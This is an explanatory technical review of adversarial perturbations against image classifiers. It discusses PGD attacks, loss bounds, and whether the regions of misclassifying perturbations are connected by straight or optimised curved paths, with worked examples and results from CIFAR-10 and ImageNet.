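# Paths between adversarial perturbations and the shape of the regions where image classifiers err

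## Adversarial perturbations, loss and connected regions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an image-recognition program mislabel it. In an example reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a program labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint to see. A single image usually has many such perturbations, and they can differ greatly. Since 2013 researchers have disagreed about whether each one is isolated among harmless changes, or whether they belong to larger regions in which one perturbation can turn gradually into another while the label stays wrong. Tabacof and Valle (2015) pointed out in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that isolated points or very thin pockets would be much less worrying than large, solid regions.

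### Classifiers, scores and loss

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image's pixels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs a label. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Images in ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, have about 150,000 values each at the usual size.

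Most modern classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, training adjusts until example images get the right labels. For an input x the network computes one score z_k for each class k. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The value p_k represents the probability that the network assigns to class k. The label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, and the margin of x is the distance from x to the nearest such input.

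Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network does on an image whose true label is y:

L(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is about 0.01 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower this loss over many images. An attacker changes one image to raise the loss on it, with the weights fixed.

### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

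If δ is the change to an image x, the network receives x + δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they looked for the shortest δ that produced a chosen wrong label. This is a targeted attack; a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Most work on paths between perturbations is non-targeted and fixes the maximum size of δ in advance, called the perturbation budget, ε.

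The size of δ depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it. The budgets below come from *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of curved paths between perturbations.

| Norm | What it measures | ε on CIFAR-10 | ε on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one number | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary length: the square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 2 |
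| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 10 | 75 |

Digital images usually store brightness in 255 steps, so the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 lets every number move by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is enough to move all 3,072 numbers by a little over two steps each, or one number by half its range. The ℓ1 budget of 10 is enough to switch ten numbers from fully dark to fully bright. In each case the allowed changes form a "ball" around the image, which is round for ℓ2, a cube for ℓ∞ and a many-cornered diamond for ℓ1.

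The standard way to find a perturbation inside the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. For the ℓ∞ norm each step is

δ_(t+1) = Π_ε( δ_t + α · sign(∇_δ L(x + δ_t, y)) )

The gradient ∇_δ L lists, for every number in the image, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, up or down, and α sets how far to go. Π_ε then returns the result to the nearest point within the budget, which for ℓ∞ means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. Kim and colleagues ran 40 such steps with α = ε/4. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss; it descends the negative of the loss.)

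PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around single images and found that the final losses were close together but the perturbations were far apart. The distances between perturbations were close to those expected between random points of the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Because the runs end at different places, we can ask about the paths between them. The same paper also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training, in which the attack perturbs the training images and training then lowers the loss on the perturbed versions.

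### The misclassification region

All the successful perturbations of one image, taken together, form its misclassification region. Kim and colleagues write it as

A = { δ : f(x + δ) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

If the network labels the original image correctly, then δ = 0 lies outside A. The definition of A requires only that the label be wrong, so for a photograph of a cat, some perturbations in A may give "dog" and others "frog". Such a mix of wrong labels is common in practice. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a variety of wrong classes close to their CIFAR-10 test images.

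A decision region, unlike A, contains every input that gets a particular label, with no budget and no reference image. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) asked whether each label has one large connected region or many separate pieces. Whether decision regions are connected does not determine whether A is. Two perturbations that both give "dog" may be connected within the dog region only by a path that leaves the ball. A "dog" perturbation and a "frog" perturbation may also be connected inside A even though no path within a single decision region links them, because either label is wrong at the boundary between dog and frog.

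The set of inputs to which the network assigns some class with high confidence is smaller again. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) study such inputs in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. They compute the loss against the class they want the network to predict, and they want that loss below 0.001, which corresponds to a probability above 0.999. For A, the loss refers to the true class, and the attacker wants it high. A perturbation can raise this loss without making the network confident in any other class, by spreading the remaining probability over several classes.

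### Paths, and two things to check along them

A path between δ₁ and δ₂ is a continuous function γ from the interval [0, 1] into the space of perturbations, with γ(0) = δ₁ and γ(1) = δ₂. A set is path-connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path that stays in the set. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) includes a version of this definition for the part of a set inside a bounded region K, where the path must also stay inside K. The condition relevant here is this version with the ball as K.

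Convexity is a stronger property than path-connectedness. In a convex set, the straight path (1 − t)δ₁ + tδ₂ between any two points stays in the set. A horseshoe is path-connected but not convex. The ball is convex in all three norms, so a straight path between two allowed perturbations always stays within the budget. A straight path between two adversarial perturbations can therefore fail only if the label becomes correct somewhere along it. This can easily happen. If δ and −δ both fool the network, the midpoint of the path between them is the original image, which the network classifies correctly.

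Tabacof and Valle noted that the condition "some wrong class outscores the right one" is not convex even for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels. With three classes, the right class can have the highest score in a flat slab around x, one wrong class to the left of the slab, and the other to the right. If the ball extends past both sides of the slab, A consists of two convex caps with no path between them, so it is disconnected.

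Experiments on paths test whether the label stays wrong and whether the loss stays high, two questions that are easy to confuse. A loss barrier is a stretch of path where the loss departs from the desired level found at both ends. Between two adversarial perturbations, the desired loss is high, so a barrier is a dip in the loss.

The loss can dip along a path while the label stays wrong. With ten classes, the label must be wrong whenever the loss is above log 10 (about 2.3), because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. So a path on which the loss falls from 15 to 5 and climbs back has a large loss barrier but never leaves A. The label must be right when the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), but between these two values a right label can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If the true class has probability 0.40 and the other nine share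 the rest equally, the label is right and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has probability 0.45 and a single rival has 0.55, the label is wrong and the loss is 0.80. Some studies of decision regions, including *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026), avoid this problem by testing only the labels.

### Pockets or contiguous regions

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, also gave the first description of their geometry. They wrote that the examples represent "low-probability (high-dimensional) 'pockets'" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They tentatively suggested that the adversarial set is extremely improbable yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", which might explain why a network that does well on test images can still be fooled near almost all of them. They added that they lacked a deep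 understanding of how often such examples appear.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the comparison exact with a toy classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never rational, so the classifier would pass any test on such numbers, yet every number has a misclassified rational number arbitrarily close to it. The paper also questions why training would produce such a strange rule.

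The comparison cannot be literally true of an ordinary neural network, because the network's scores change continuously with the pixels. If a wrong class is strictly ahead at x + δ, it stays ahead under any sufficiently small further change, so every such perturbation has a neighbourhood of others that cause the same error. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how strongly each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, could amplify a change. The product of their bounds is roughly 790,000, which guarantees only a minute neighbourhood. This left open how wide the regions of error are and whether they connect.

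*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) took the opposite view a year later, attributing adversarial examples to the networks' near-linearity. (Szegedy and Goodfellow worked on both papers.) For a linear score w·x, a change δ adds w·δ. Choosing δ = ε · sign(w) adds εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight, so imperceptible changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the score. On this account, the exact point hardly matters, because any δ will work if it is long enough and points sufficiently in the right direction.

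Their evidence on the geometry was a plot for a single image of a handwritten 4. They moved the image along the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient and recorded all ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. They concluded that adversarial examples occur in "contiguous regions" of that line and "not in fine pockets". Because this finding covers only one direction at a time, it does not establish whether two perturbations found separately belong to the same region.

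The two accounts nevertheless imply different results along a path between two adversarial perturbations. If the perturbations sit in scattered pockets, a straight path should leave the first pocket almost at once. The label should then return to the correct one, and the loss should fall to about what a random change of the same size produces. Bending the path would not help, since no connected region of adversarial perturbations would join the two pockets. If instead the scores are close to linear and a single wrong class is involved, A is the part of the ball where g·δ exceeds some threshold c, for a fixed direction g. Along a straight path, g·δ is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so it stays above c and the label stays wrong throughout.

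Neither paper addressed the cases between these extremes. In the three-class example, each of the two caps is a contiguous region in Goodfellow and colleagues' sense, but no path joins them. A region could also be connected but so bent that only a curved path between two perturbations stays inside it. Later work has added evidence that adversarial perturbations are not isolated points, including Tabacof and Valle's tests with random noise and the boundary distances that Paiton and colleagues measured in 2026. However, a wide neighbourhood around one perturbation does not guarantee a path to another.

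### Mode connectivity: from weights to inputs

The idea of searching for such routes came from research on training. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights produces two different settings of the weights, both with low loss. Researchers call these settings modes, or minima. In 2018 two groups independently found that modes are connected by routes along which the loss stays low. Researchers had previously pictured them as the bottoms of separate valleys.

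Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, first tried the straight path between two trained networks, averaging their weights in changing proportions. Halfway along this path, the error of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. They then let the path bend at one point, and repeatedly computed the loss at a random place on the path and moved the bend to lower it. The loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting path. A smooth curve with one adjustable control point worked as well.

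Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for paths between minima that keep the highest loss along the way as low as possible. They used a method from molecular physics that treats the path as an elastic band and pulls it away from regions of high loss. They concluded that minima are best seen as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss", a finding called mode connectivity.

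Weight-space experiments vary the network and keep the images fixed, whereas experiments on adversarial perturbations vary one image and keep the network fixed. The loss is therefore measured on a single image instead of a whole dataset, and the path must stay within a perturbation budget, which weight-space paths do not have. Reordering a network's internal units gives different weights that compute the same function, which is known to contribute to mode connectivity, but pixels have no similar symmetry when the network is fixed. The goal is also a high loss instead of a low one. Kim and colleagues, who adapted the curve-fitting method to perturbations, describe this as the same idea with the objective inverted, so the counterpart of Draxler and colleagues' best path is the one whose lowest loss is as high as possible.

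Some work on robustness uses the older kind of path, which runs through weight space rather than the space of perturbations. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) joined an ordinarily trained network to an adversarially trained one by a curve through weight space. The loss under attack had a barrier along the curve, but the ordinary loss did not. Every point on the curve is a different network, so the barrier gives no evidence about whether the adversarial perturbations of one image are connected for a single network.

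## Straight paths: what happens between two perturbations

The simplest route from one adversarial perturbation to another is the straight path, which mixes the two patterns in changing proportions. It requires no search, and it stays within the budget because in any norm the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. For t between 0 and 1,

‖(1 − t)δ₁ + tδ₂‖ ≤ (1 − t)‖δ₁‖ + t‖δ₂‖ ≤ (1 − t)ε + tε = ε

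If the two end images are valid, the same averaging keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so every point on the path is an image an attacker could use.

The perturbation usually weakens towards the middle of the path. Two perturbations of ℓ2 length ε at right angles have a midpoint of length ε/√2, or about 0.71ε. If two ℓ∞ perturbations both change every pixel value by the maximum amount, their midpoint keeps the full change where their signs agree and has no change where they differ. Whether the label stays wrong depends on how much of each perturbation can be removed before the attack fails.

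### What the loss implies about the label

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that the limits given earlier for ten classes, log 2 and log 10, become log 2 and log K for any number of classes K. They start from the cross-entropy loss written in terms of score differences:

L = log( 1 + Σ_(k≠y) exp(z_k − z_y) )

If the label is right, every difference z_k − z_y is negative, so each of the K − 1 exponentials is below 1 and the loss is below log K. If the label is wrong, at least one difference is zero or more, so its exponential is at least 1 and the loss is at least log 2. Neither bound can be improved, because some scores give losses arbitrarily close to each.

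With two classes the limits coincide, and the loss determines the label. With more classes, the label can be right or wrong when the loss is between the limits, and the upper limit is 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A loss of 5 there means the true class has a probability of only 0.7%, yet the label is still right if the other 999 classes share the rest equally. We can therefore infer little about the label from loss curves along ImageNet paths unless the loss is very high or very low.

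The margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the true class's score, avoids the problem. It is negative when the label is right and zero or more when the label is wrong (counting ties as errors, as Le and colleagues do). Most attacks nevertheless maximise cross-entropy, and Le and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Robey and others that maximising cross-entropy can miss a misclassified input within the budget.

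### The loss between separate PGD runs

Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight paths in 2017, while investigating whether PGD reliably finds the worst perturbations. They used ℓ∞ budgets on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They first followed 20 PGD runs from random starting points around the same image. The loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. The 100,000 restarts described earlier covered five images from each dataset, on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The final losses had no outliers and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

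Along the straight segment between the points where two attack runs ended, the loss was highest at the endpoints and fell by a constant factor in the middle. Even so, the loss was considerably higher everywhere on the segment than at a random point in the ball, which is evidence against the idea that high-loss points lie in scattered pockets.

The dip is unsurprising. If the scores are linear in the pixels, every difference z_k − z_y changes linearly along the path, and the formula above then makes the loss a convex function of t, which sags below the straight line between its ends. Suppose one perturbation of a cat photograph gives "dog" and another gives "frog". At the dog end, the score for "dog" is 10 above the score for "cat" and the score for "frog" is 6 below it. At the frog end, "dog" and "frog" swap scores. The loss is about 10 at both ends. Halfway along, both wrong classes score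 2 above "cat" and the loss falls to 2.76, but the label is wrong along the whole path. If the weaker class had instead scored 12 below "cat" at each end, both wrong classes would score 1 below "cat" at the midpoint, where the loss would be 0.55 and the label would be right.

Linearity cannot be the full explanation, however. If the scores were linear across the whole ball and one wrong class dominated, every ℓ∞ run would end at the same corner of the cube, but the perturbations from these runs were nearly orthogonal. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the loss gradient at the original image. The scores must therefore be appreciably nonlinear within the perturbation budget.

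Mądry and colleagues described the loss along the segments but not the labels, and did not say how large the constant factor was. A drop to a third would take a loss of 15 at the ends to 5, which guarantees a wrong label on CIFAR-10, but it would take a loss of 3 to 1, where the label could be right or wrong. The experiment is therefore least informative about labels for adversarially trained networks, whose final losses were low.

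These results are now mainly of historical interest, and later researchers found exceptions to the clustering of losses. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked MNIST networks trained with Clean Logit Pairing, a defence that constrains the scores. They ran PGD 10,000 times on single images. A loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, and on some images PGD reached such a loss only from a lucky starting point. A single run of 200 steps left the network's accuracy at 29.1%, but taking the best of 10,000 such runs reduced it to 4.1%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found tightly clustered losses on randomly selected images, but where PGD failed and a stronger attack succeeded, the final loss on some images varied between restarts.

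Any path experiment that takes its endpoints from PGD also has a selection effect. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an exact solver to find which MNIST images had an adversarial perturbation within the budget, and checked how often PGD found one. PGD succeeded less often when the smallest adversarial perturbation was large. The paper's explanation is that PGD succeeds only if its random starting point lies in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, meaning the set of points from which gradient steps lead there. A tiny isolated pocket with a small basin would rarely supply an endpoint, so tests between PGD endpoints would rarely detect it. Mądry and colleagues likewise accepted that their restarts could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

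### A worked example with two wrong classes

A two-dimensional example shows how the distance to the decision boundary can determine whether a straight path works. The original image is at the origin. The network answers "dog" if the first coordinate of δ exceeds d, and "frog" if the second coordinate exceeds d. If both do, it gives one of these two answers, and either is wrong. Everywhere else it correctly answers "cat". The image is therefore at distance d from each wrong region. The budget is 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and the two perturbations to be joined are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

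The straight path between the two perturbations is (0.5(1 − t), 0.5t). The label is wrong when t < 1 − 2d, because of the "dog" component, or when t > 2d, because of the "frog" component. An arc along the edge of the ball would instead keep the perturbation at its full length of 0.5.

| d | Straight path | Arc along the edge of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | wrong label throughout | wrong label throughout |
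| 0.3 | right label for t between 0.4 and 0.6 | wrong label throughout |
| 0.4 | right label for t between 0.2 and 0.8 | right label in the middle |

At d = 0.2 the dog stretch and the frog stretch overlap. At d = 0.3 they do not, but only because the straight path passes too close to the origin. Its midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), has a length of 0.354, while the arc passes through (0.354, 0.354), which is inside both half-planes. Two straight segments that meet at (0.35, 0.35) would also work. At d = 0.4 no path within the budget can succeed. A path from one half-plane to the other must cross their overlap, and the nearest point of the overlap, (0.4, 0.4), is at a distance of d√2 = 0.566, which exceeds the budget.

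In general, the straight path works here if d is below ε/2, and some curved path works if d is below ε/√2 (about 0.71ε). For larger d, up to ε, the misclassification region consists of two separate caps. If the directions from the image to the two boundaries differ by an angle φ, the half-planes begin to overlap at distance d/cos(φ/2) from the image. Perturbations across the two boundaries are therefore easiest to connect when the boundaries face nearly the same way. When they face opposite ways, the half-planes never meet, as in the earlier example of a flat slab with a wrong class on each side.

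The answer also depends on the norm, even for the same boundaries. In two dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball is a square that includes the corner (ε, ε), so these two half-planes overlap inside the ball whenever it reaches either of them. In an ℓ1 ball, the point (d, d) has norm 2d, so the half-planes overlap inside the ball only if d is below ε/2. The straight path from (ε, 0) to (0, ε) stays within the two half-planes under the same condition, so a curved path has no advantage. Real decision boundaries are neither flat nor aligned with individual pixels, so these thresholds are only a guide.

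### Straight paths on ImageNet

Kim and colleagues tested the labels directly in 2026. They used an ordinary vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and it classified 84.4% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. They joined pairs of PGD perturbations by straight paths and checked the label at 50 evenly spaced interior points on each path. They ran 25 cases for each combination of norm and setting. In the single-image setting, both perturbations came from one image of an Egyptian cat. In the paired settings, the two perturbations came from different images, and a point counted as a success only if it fooled the network on both. The table gives the average percentage of successful points.

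| Norm | One image | Both of two images, same class | Both of two images, different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 100.0 | 35.0 | 33.5 |
| ℓ2 | 100.0 | 37.4 | 35.1 |
| ℓ1 | 97.6 | 29.0 | 11.8 |

For a single image, the straight path was enough in almost every case. The ℓ1 average was 97.6% with a standard deviation of 11.8 across 25 cases, which implies that 24 paths succeeded at every sampled point and one succeeded at only about 40% of them. For these images, the misclassification region looks much more like one thick region than scattered pockets.

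The paired results concern a stricter condition, since the path has to stay where both images are misclassified. Its ends need not meet that condition, because PGD fitted each end to one image only. Kim and colleagues describe the results as a substantial drop in connectivity, but the separate success rates are more informative. In the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests, each image was misclassified at 66% to 69% of the points. Two sets that each cover about two thirds of a path must share at least about a third of it. The observed overlap was almost exactly that minimum, so both images were classified correctly at fewer than 1% of the points.

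The first perturbation probably kept working on its own image for the first two thirds of the path, and the second on its own image for the last two thirds. If so, a perturbation still worked at about a third of its original strength, even with part of an unrelated perturbation added. This would also explain the perfect single-image scores, because at the midpoint of a single-image path each perturbation has half its strength, which is more than either needs. In the half-plane example, d would be about a third of the budget, well inside the range where straight paths work. The ℓ1 paths had a smaller margin. About 10% of their points failed on both images when the classes matched, and about 18% when they differed.

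These results come from one undefended network and two kinds of animal. Judging by the half-plane example, straight paths should fail when the boundary is further away relative to the budget, which is what adversarial training aims to achieve.

Fifty points can also miss a short stretch with the right label. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an exact alternative called ExactLine. It applies to networks that combine weighted sums with simple switching operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Along a line, the scores of such a network change linearly between the points where units switch on or off. ExactLine finds all these points by following the line through the network layer by layer, and simple algebra then gives any place where the label changes. The method often takes only seconds on networks with more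 than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ExactLine with sampling on ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Evenly spaced samples along one line missed a stretch of "strong left" within a region of "weak left", which ExactLine found. ExactLine also works on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, but as it stands it could not certify the ImageNet paths, because a vision transformer contains operations that are not piecewise linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to test the main assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account of adversarial examples, and rejected that assumption on several networks.

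### From the original image to a perturbation

The line from the original image to x + δ is also a straight path, with the right label at one end and the wrong label at the other. If the scores are linear, the points where the true class has the highest score form a convex set. A straight line that leaves a convex set never re-enters it, so the label can change from right to wrong only once along the line. A longer step in the same direction would therefore always be at least as effective as a shorter one.

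Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) found networks that break this rule in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. They, a different group from the one behind the ImageNet test, studied a faster form of adversarial training that replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of fixed length along the sign of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 this took 3.2 hours, compared with 11.1 hours for training with seven PGD steps. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes almost immune to FGSM but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. Their final network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.1% under a 50-step PGD attack.

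To see what had happened, they took images that the network classified correctly both without any perturbation and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 points on the line between the two. On many of these lines, the label was wrong partway along and right again at the end, which they called decision boundary distortion. In one training run, the distortion appeared at the 22nd pass through the data, exactly when accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared between the 45th and 72nd passes, while that accuracy recovered, and then returned for good. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never showed the distortion.

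Kim, Lee and Lee attribute the distortion to the fixed step length, because training corrects the label at the far end of each line without checking points closer to the image. To fix this, they kept the single-step direction but tested a few shorter steps along it, and trained on the shortest one that caused an error. With three test points per line, accuracy under the 50-step attack was 33.9% instead of 0.1%, which supports their explanation.

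Other groups have seen the same pattern. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that small perturbations are more effective than large ones after the collapse, and suggested that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed training points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also found distorted intervals in a network trained with FGSM. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a warning sign before the collapse is that the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it.

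In a distorted network, part of the misclassification region is a layer with correctly labelled points on both sides. Moving the path outwards to the edge of the ball worked at d = 0.3 in the half-plane example, but here it could take the path out of the region. The best path between two perturbations may therefore lie well inside the ball.

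## Optimised curved paths between perturbations

Images along a path that bends away from the original image can stay misclassified even when some along the straight path are classified correctly. Kim and colleagues, who ran the straight-path test on ImageNet, searched for such curved paths with a curve-fitting method that Garipov and colleagues had devised to connect the weights of two networks. The method fixes the two perturbations and optimises the path between them.

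### How the optimiser bends the path

The path is a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth arc determined by three points:

B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)δ_c + t²δ₂

The curve starts at δ₁ when t = 0 and ends at δ₂ when t = 1. It bends towards the third point, the control point δ_c, but does not normally pass through it. At t = 0.5 the three weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, so the middle of the curve lies halfway between δ_c and the midpoint of δ₁ and δ₂.

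The method has six steps:

1. Run PGD twice to obtain δ₁ and δ₂. Relative to the budget, the steps are shorter for ℓ2 (ε/5) and ℓ1 (ε/10) than for ℓ∞.
2. Place δ_c at the midpoint, (δ₁ + δ₂)/2. The formula then reduces to (1 − t)δ₁ + tδ₂, so the search begins from the straight path.
3. Draw 20 random values of t, compute B(t) for each, and project any point that exceeds the budget back into the ball.
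4. Add each projected point to the image, compute the loss, and move δ_c in the direction that raises the average loss.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until δ_c has moved 30 times.
6. Check the label at 50 evenly spaced values of t, from 0.02 to 0.98.

For a single image, the search therefore tries to maximise

E_(t ~ U(0,1)) [ L(x + Π_ε(B(t)), y) ]

where E denotes the average over values of t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only δ_c changes during the search. To move it, Kim and colleagues used Adam, a widely used optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to set a separate step size for every number it adjusts.

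If δ_c lies inside the ball, so does the whole curve, because the three weights are never negative and sum to 1. The projection matters only when δ_c moves outside. Letting δ_c move outside is useful because the curve goes only part of the way towards its control point.

The half-plane example with d = 0.3 shows this. The ends are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the search starts with δ_c at (0.25, 0.25), which gives the straight path that fails in the middle. Suppose the optimiser moves δ_c to (0.5, 0.5). The middle of the curve is then

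¼(0.5, 0) + ½(0.5, 0.5) + ¼(0, 0.5) = (0.375, 0.375)

This point has a length of 0.530, slightly over the budget of 0.5. Projection shortens it to (0.354, 0.354), which is inside both the "dog" and "frog" half-planes. All the other interior points of the curve also lie outside the ball, so projection turns the whole curve into the arc along the ball's edge, and the label is wrong throughout. If δ_c had to stay within the ball, the best symmetrical choice would be (0.354, 0.354), which would put the middle of the curve at (0.302, 0.302). That would barely work for d = 0.3 and would fail for d = 0.31, although a successful path exists for any d up to 0.354.

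### Three settings and their results

Kim and colleagues tested the curves in three settings, which differ in the images that a perturbation has to fool.

| Setting | Images | On CIFAR-10 | On ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one image | a cat | an Egyptian cat |
| B | two images of the same class | two cats | two Egyptian cats |
| C | two images of different classes | a cat and a dog | an Egyptian cat and a Labrador retriever |

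As in the straight-path test, there were 25 cases per setting. In Settings B and C, the two perturbations again come from different images, and a point on the path must fool the network on both. The ImageNet network was again the vision transformer. For CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that classified 95.1% of the test images correctly. Neither network had adversarial training.

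On ImageNet, the optimised curves had near-perfect success rates in all three settings. This was a large improvement in Settings B and C, where the straight paths had fooled the network on both images at only about 12% to 37% of their points. Success rates were lowest on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, where they also varied widely between cases.

A curve with a wrong label at every sampled point is good evidence that its ends are connected. The ends may still be connected if some points are labelled correctly, because the optimiser may have stopped too early or the connecting path may need more than one bend. The low ℓ1 scores therefore do not show that the ℓ1 misclassification regions are disconnected.

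Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method finds gaps that sampling can miss, but it works only along straight lines, so it cannot check a Bézier curve. It could check a chain of two straight segments, the other kind of path that Garipov and colleagues used for weights. If the bend in the chain is inside the ball, so is the whole chain, and no projection is needed. With such a path, an exact test could replace the sampled one for a network such as ResNet-18.

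### One image: little room for improvement

Setting A directly tests whether one image's misclassification region is connected. On ImageNet, the results for straight paths were already nearly conclusive, because curved paths could add at most 2.4 percentage points, and only for ℓ1. Vrabel and colleagues likewise found that, in trained networks, paths between different images with similar predictions need to deviate only slightly from a straight line.

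Kim and colleagues conclude from the comparison with straight paths that connectivity does not follow trivially from interpolation, and that optimising the curve is important. The comparison supports this only for pairs of images. It used only ImageNet, so we cannot tell how much of the curves' success on CIFAR-10 came from bending them.

An adversarially trained network would be a more demanding test for a single image. Its decision boundaries should be further from the image, and for some images the distance could be between about 0.5 and 0.71 of the budget, the range in which curved paths have an advantage in the half-plane example.

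### Two images: a different question

Let A₁ and A₂ be the misclassification regions of the two images in Setting B or C. A point on the path succeeds only if it lies in both regions, but PGD ensures only that δ₁ lies in A₁ and δ₂ in A₂. If δ₁ does not fool the network on the second image, the path starts outside the overlap of A₁ and A₂, and the first few points on a straight path will fail too.

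The failure of a straight path in these settings does not show that either region is disconnected, because any path from δ₁ to a point outside A₁ has to leave A₁ somewhere, even if A₁ is convex. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores fit the simpler explanation that each perturbation kept causing an error on its own image until its strength had fallen to about a third of the original.

The successful curves show that some perturbations fool the network on both images, and that a curve can reach them quickly from either end. They do not show that two perturbations in the overlap can always be joined, because the ends of the curves may lie outside the overlap. Perturbations that fool a network on both images were already known to exist. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had reported single, very small perturbations that make a network misclassify most natural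 images, and fooling it on only two chosen images is a much weaker requirement.

The paired settings also reverse the usual pattern of mode connectivity. When Zhao and colleagues used limited data to fit the same kind of Bézier curve between two networks, the worst network was usually near t = 0.5, furthest from both trained ends. With a pair of images, perturbations in the middle of the curve can most easily cause errors on both, and those at the ends are the weakest.

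A fairer test of connectivity would run PGD on both images at once, so that δ₁ and δ₂ each fool the network on both, and then try the straight path. If such perturbations also still fool the network at a third of their strength, the straight path would probably succeed. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial examples "lie on connected manifolds", but the evidence better fits the more cautious wording in their lay summary, which describes successful changes as "often connected".

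### How far the control point can move

The optimiser's settings raise another question about the near-perfect scores. The calculation below is inferred from the published settings, not measured. It assumes that projection applies to the points on the curve, as in the steps above, and that δ_c can leave the ball.

Kingma and Ba showed that Adam changes each value it optimises by at most about the learning rate in one step. Kim and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.01 and took 30 steps, so each of the control point's values could move by up to about 0.30. That is about 9.6 times the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255, or about 0.031.

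For the other norms, the possible distances are even larger, because a step of 0.01 in each of thousands of values adds up. The table gives the maximum distances as multiples of the budget.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, 30 steps | ImageNet, one step | ImageNet, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.32ε | 9.6ε | 0.64ε | 19ε |
| ℓ2 | 1.1ε | 33ε | 1.9ε | 58ε |
| ℓ1 | 3.1ε | 92ε | 20ε | 602ε |

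For the first step, these figures are close to the actual distances. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, and the two are equal in magnitude at the first step, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full 0.01. A single step can therefore be longer than the whole budget under the ℓ2 norm.

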